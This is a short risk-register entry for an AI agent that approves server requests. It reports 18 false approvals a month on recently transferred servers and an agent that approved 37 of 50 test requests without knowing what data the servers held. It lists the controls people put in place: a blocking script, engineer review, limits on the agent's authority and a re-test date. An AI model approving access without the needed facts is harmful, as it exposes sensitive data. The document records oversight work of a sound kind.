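| Evidence | 18 false approvals a month concern servers that recently changed hands. In tests, the agent approved 37 of 50 requests without being told what data the server held |
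| Control | The deployment script blocks paths to payment data and rejects scans more than a day old. Engineers review the 200 riskiest remaining approvals with the live scan on screen |
| Agent's authority | Adviser only for any server that has changed hands in the last 90 days |
| Owner | Head of network security |
| Residual risk | The rule blocks 12 of the 18 and engineers catch 3.6, which leaves about 2.4 a month, or $12,000 in expected losses. The chief information security officer has accepted this until the re-test |
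| Re-test date | 11 January 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools, data sources or thresholds change |
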